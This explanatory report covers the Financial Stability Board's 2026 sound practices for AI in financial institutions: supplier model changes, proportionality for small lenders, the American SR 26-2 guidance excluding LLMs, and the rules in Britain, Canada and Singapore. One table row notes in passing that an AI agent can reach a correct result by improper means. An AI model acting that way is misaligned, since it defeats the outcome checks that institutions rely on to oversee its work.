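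If the information is still insufficient, the institution can use much the same compensating controls as for a hard-to-explain model: more testing, narrower use and closer human review. It can also ask for a warranty or an indemnity, under which the supplier pays for certain losses. An indemnity may repay the institution, but it does not prevent harm to customers. The FSB says the institution may decide not to use the model if these measures are not enough.

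The missing information matters more for some tasks than for others. Suppose a bank wants an LLM to copy debt figures from company accounts into a table. It can test the LLM on 1,000 private files for which it already has the right figures. If the LLM does well, the bank knows most of what it needs to know, whatever the training data were. The bank can't run such a quick test on a model that predicts defaults over five years, so it needs to know which borrowers the model learned from and whether the data include a recession. If the supplier refuses to disclose this, the bank has a much stronger reason to look elsewhere than it would for the copying task.

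For important uses, the Financial Stability Board also wants an exit strategy, such as a second supplier or the ability to do the work by hand. Switching suppliers is harder than naming another one in a plan, because the bank would have to validate the replacement, and instructions written for one LLM may work badly with another. A manual fallback works only if the bank keeps enough people who know how to do the job.

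### When the supplier changes the model

An institution may validate one version of a model and later end up using another. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may change the underlying model "without adequate notice", leaving institutions unaware of changes that could affect its performance. It recommends that institutions ask, before buying, how much human oversight the supplier applies when releasing updates. In a case study, some international banks put notification clauses in their contracts and schedule periodic reassessments. The FSB's text on suppliers sets no minimum notice period.

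Notice helps only if the bank can act on it. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so the bank can test the new one before switching. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can decide when to change it, but must also maintain and secure it.

The bank can look for unannounced changes by regularly running the same set of files with known answers. The set must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If an update raises the error rate from 3% to 6%, a set of 100 files will typically show three more errors, which could easily be chance. A set of 500 will show about 15 more, which is harder to explain that way. Extracted debt figures are easy to check because software can compare them with the right answers, whereas summaries need human graders each time.

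### Smaller institutions and large suppliers

A large bank may be able to make disclosure a condition of a valuable contract. A credit union that spends a few thousand dollars a year will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and it is less likely to employ anyone who could design a good test. Yet ready-made AI may be especially useful to such institutions, and the Financial Stability Board reports that in some countries they already work with AI suppliers on credit scoring.

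The FSB's main answer is proportionality, which lets smaller, simpler and less connected institutions apply only the relevant practices, or modify them. This is reasonable for an LLM that drafts letters but less convincing for credit scoring, where a biased model harms a rejected applicant as much at a small lender as at a large one. Proportionality also treats each institution separately. If 20 small lenders buy the same scoring model, each may be too small to justify a thorough check, although together they may lend as much as a big bank.

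Some of the FSB's other suggestions fit this problem better. Institutions can share the cost of auditing a common supplier, and they can work with authorities and suppliers on model cards designed for finance. A group of lenders has more bargaining power than any one of them, and an auditor acting for all 20 could look for an error that they share. These arrangements depend on the supplier's cooperation, which the FSB cannot compel.

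## Do existing rules on model risk cover AI, and what has the FSB added?

In 2024 the FSB concluded that existing rules and supervision deal with many of the vulnerabilities linked to AI, but might not go far enough. It asked national authorities and international standard setters to check for gaps, monitor AI more closely and improve their own skills, including by using AI in supervision. Supervisors, especially in the United States and Britain, had already written guidance on model risk with statistical models in mind. The American guidance has since changed, and the new version does not cover LLMs or AI agents.

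### The American guidance and its replacement

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 addressed banks of any size that the Federal Reserve or the OCC supervised, according to Management Solutions (2026). It did not have the force of law, but examiners criticised banks that fell short of it.

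On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so examiners can no longer fault a bank simply for departing from the guidance. Examiners can still act if a bank breaks the law or controls its models so badly that the practice is unsafe or unsound.

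SR 26-2 also covers fewer tools. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count as models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps other AI in scope.

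The guidance therefore covers a neural network that predicts defaults but not an LLM that summarises loan files. Even without the footnote, it probably would not have covered the LLM, because a summary is not a quantitative estimate. SR 11-7 was also limited to quantitative estimates, so it was already doubtful whether it covered LLMs.

The footnote matters more when an LLM produces a number. Suppose a bank replaces its neural network with an LLM that reads each application and estimates the chance of default. The guidance no longer applies, even though the bank makes the same kinds of loans, can suffer the same losses, and has a model that is harder to validate.

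Commentators disagree about how much the exclusion matters. One American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still need to govern it. The footnote supports the second view, since the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls on tools outside the guidance. But each bank must then decide how much testing of an LLM is enough. In April the agencies said they would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which could lead to more specific guidance.

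### Wider definitions in Britain, Canada and Singapore

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, published its statement on model risk, SS1/23, in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. The statement sets expectations rather than legal rules, but supervisors would probably demand changes from a bank that ignored it. It applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, a permission many smaller banks don't have.

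Britain's SS1/23 covers more AI than the American guidance. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so an LLM that writes summaries can count as a model. The regulator also expects banks to consider similar controls for rule-based tools that strongly affect business decisions, even if those tools are not models. The Financial Stability Board still cited SS1/23 in June 2026 as an example that institutions could build on.

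Canada has gone further by bringing AI into its general rules on model risk. In September 2025, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

Singapore chose separate guidelines for AI. Its central bank and financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), lets institutions adopt approaches proportionate to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026). The draft MAS published in November 2025 applied to all financial institutions and covered generative AI and AI agents.

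A wide definition can also leave validators less time for the model that estimates loan losses, if every tool that drafts an email needs an inventory entry, a risk rating and a periodic review. Separate AI guidelines can make an institution assess the same neural network twice, once as a model and once as AI.

### How well the usual tasks fit AI

The tasks in the American guidance still make sense for AI, though some are much harder to carry out. The right-hand column below includes difficulties with LLMs and agents. A bank could voluntarily apply the same principles to these systems.

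| Task | What carries over | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation | Competent critics with the standing to demand changes review the model | Few people outside the supplier know enough to challenge an LLM's design |
| Ongoing monitoring | Staff watch for changes in customers, products and markets | The supplier may change the model itself |
| Outcomes analysis | The bank compares predicted with actual defaults | A summary has no later outcome, and an agent can reach the right result improperly |
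| Data assessment | The bank checks the quality and relevance of its own data | The bank cannot inspect most of an LLM's training data |
| Vendor models | The bank tests what it buys and monitors it in use | The bank needs to understand the design and development data, which suppliers may keep secret |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies eased one of these difficulties by accepting that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and that a bank may do better to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. This suits a neural network, which isn't based on a theory of borrowers. However, the bank then relies more on explanation methods such as SHAP and is more exposed to their weaknesses.

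The agencies also want a bank to consider the combined risk of its models, including their reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods. A bank that did this well might notice that its mortgage and credit card models share a flaw. But the guidance deals with one bank at a time, so the bank would not learn that 19 competitors had bought the same mortgage model.

Many institutions fall outside such regimes. Suppose an American bank with $50 billion in assets, a bank with $5 billion and an online lender without a banking licence all buy the same neural network to score borrowers. SR 26-2 is aimed at the first, will often have little relevance to the second and does not apply to the third. American consumer law requires all three to give rejected applicants specific reasons, but a lender can do that and still have a model that badly underestimates losses in a recession.

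### How the FSB drew up the sound practices

The 12 sound practices are meant for all types of financial institution and all types of AI, so they cover much of what the American guidance leaves out. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the work, according to the FSB (2026). Her group reported to a committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation chaired by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision.

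The Financial Stability Board (FSB) called the draft a "menu" of practices and said it did not intend to create an international standard or steer institutions toward a particular technology. Institutions that adopt the practices must still comply with local law. The FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, the most advanced AI, although some would help, Orrick (2026) notes.

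Voluntary practices can still be influential. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). For example, a supervisor who knows that other banks keep a register of their AI can ask a bank why it doesn't, but an online lender that no authority supervises for model risk will not face that question.

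### Practices 1 to 4: governing AI across the institution

The first four practices concern the whole institution, and the others concern particular uses of AI. The following details of practices 1 to 6 come from the consultation version.

Sound practice 1 makes the board and senior management responsible for deciding what the institution wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. For example, they might ban fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The FSB wants the board to receive information that lets it revisit these choices, including past decisions not to use AI. This information can cover failures as well as benefits such as time saved. Some large financial groups have sent directors and senior managers to master classes on AI and set productivity targets, but they admit that the value AI adds is hard to measure.

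Sound practice 2 covers clear responsibility. Many institutions use "three lines of defence": the business unit that uses the AI manages its risks, a separate risk function challenges the unit, and auditors check both. The FSB calls it "essential" that testing and risk management remain independent and functionally separate from development teams. The American agencies are less strict, wanting people who challenge a model to be sufficiently independent but writing that the quality of validation depends on rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. This flexibility may help a small bank whose only AI experts built the system, but it also makes it easier for developers to approve their own work.

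Under sound practice 3, an institution adds AI to its existing risk controls and keeps a record of each use. The record can include the underlying model, the supplier, permitted and prohibited purposes, known limitations, test results and the people responsible. The FSB organises these records by use rather than by model, so a bank that uses one LLM to summarise loan files, draft letters and answer employees' questions should document all three uses, whether or not the LLM counts as a "model" under national guidance.

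Some large international banks keep these records in dedicated software, while others that use less AI keep them in spreadsheets. For AI agents, banks have added to the records which tools each agent can use and the limits on its actions. Some of the more advanced banks "certify" an agent for use within set boundaries, so that other teams can reuse it. No single bank can solve the problem of many lenders relying on the same model, but a supervisor who collected these records from 20 lenders could detect it if they all named the model in the same way.

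Sound practice 4 covers keeping up as AI changes, including basic training for all staff, specialist training for validators and auditors, and reviews of controls after failures and near-misses. In one case study, a bank large enough to matter to the global financial system began with research, then let its business lines develop AI separately. When it saw the limits of this approach, it created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive and applies the same security and compliance standards across the bank. Authorities can also help institutions learn. Since 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a programme that gives banks supervisory guidance and computing power to try out generative AI.

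### Practices 5 and 6: rating a use and choosing the AI

Sound practice 5 asks institutions to assess the materiality and the risk of each use, at the start and again later. Materiality is how much the use matters to the institution's survival, its critical operations and its main legal duties, including those to customers. A use's risk can differ from its materiality. For example, a simple, well-tested formula that approves half of a bank's mortgages is highly material but may be fairly unlikely to go wrong. An agent that books meeting rooms matters little to the bank, but it is riskier than its task suggests if it can also read everyone's email.

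A bank that looked only at materiality might review the booking agent too lightly, and one that looked only at risk might do the same with the mortgage formula. Ratings also go out of date. Employees may first use an LLM to find passages in loan files and later rely on it to assess the borrower, without anyone changing the software or the rating.

The FSB suggests that institutions build on national model risk guidance when they make these assessments, and cites the American guidance of April 2026 as one example. American banks can borrow principles from that guidance for LLMs and agents, but there is no agreed way to apply them.

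Under the FSB's sound practice 6, institutions should choose AI to suit their objectives, their operational and technical needs, and the materiality and risk of the use. An institution should therefore start with the task rather than a product it has already bought. For example, a bank may need only ordinary software to copy debt figures from accounts in a standard format, and it can test that software more easily than an LLM. The FSB says institutions may also need to consider the risk of not adopting AI. A bank that keeps an old fraud system because it is easy to explain may miss fraud that a newer model would catch.

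### What respondents wanted, and what changed

Industry groups liked the draft partly because it left firms so much freedom. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, welcomed the recognition that institutions can adapt their existing processes. It also urged international bodies to coordinate their work to avoid fragmented rules, according to its summary. A bank operating in both New York and Toronto already faces one regime that excludes LLMs and another that will cover AI more broadly. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance also generally supported the non-prescriptive approach.

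Some respondents wanted more from the FSB. RGP's *Response to Consultation* criticised the discussion of risks as "far thinner" than that of benefits, because detailed case studies supported the benefits while the risks were mostly general bullet points. This matters for model risk because a validator learns more from an account of how a model failed, what the failure cost and who noticed it than from a warning that performance may degrade.

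Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found the sound practices comprehensive and generally clear. It wanted the FSB to acknowledge wider dangers from the AI boom, such as AI companies' now large share of stock indices and the possibility that AI spending crowds out lending to other businesses. The group accepted that the practices could not resolve these dangers, which do not depend on whether a bank's own models work.

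In a speech on 7 July 2026, while the consultation was open, Bowman argued for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk uses of AI and said she was working with regulators abroad to emphasise innovation in banking (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman: Low-risk AI usage should get lighter regulatory touch*). The draft already allowed streamlined processes for low-materiality, low-risk uses. The case for a lighter touch is strong when validators are scarce and mistakes do little harm. But the institution usually decides which uses are low-risk, and a business unit in a hurry has a reason to choose the lower rating.

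DIGIT reports that the final version keeps the 12 practices, their voluntary status and the lighter treatment of smaller institutions and lower-risk uses. This preserves the flexibility that industry groups and Bowman valued. The additions on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers give institutions more to consider where older guidance on model risk fits worst. The revisions DIGIT lists do not address the wider economic dangers that Better Markets raised. The FSB plans to update the practices as the technology develops.
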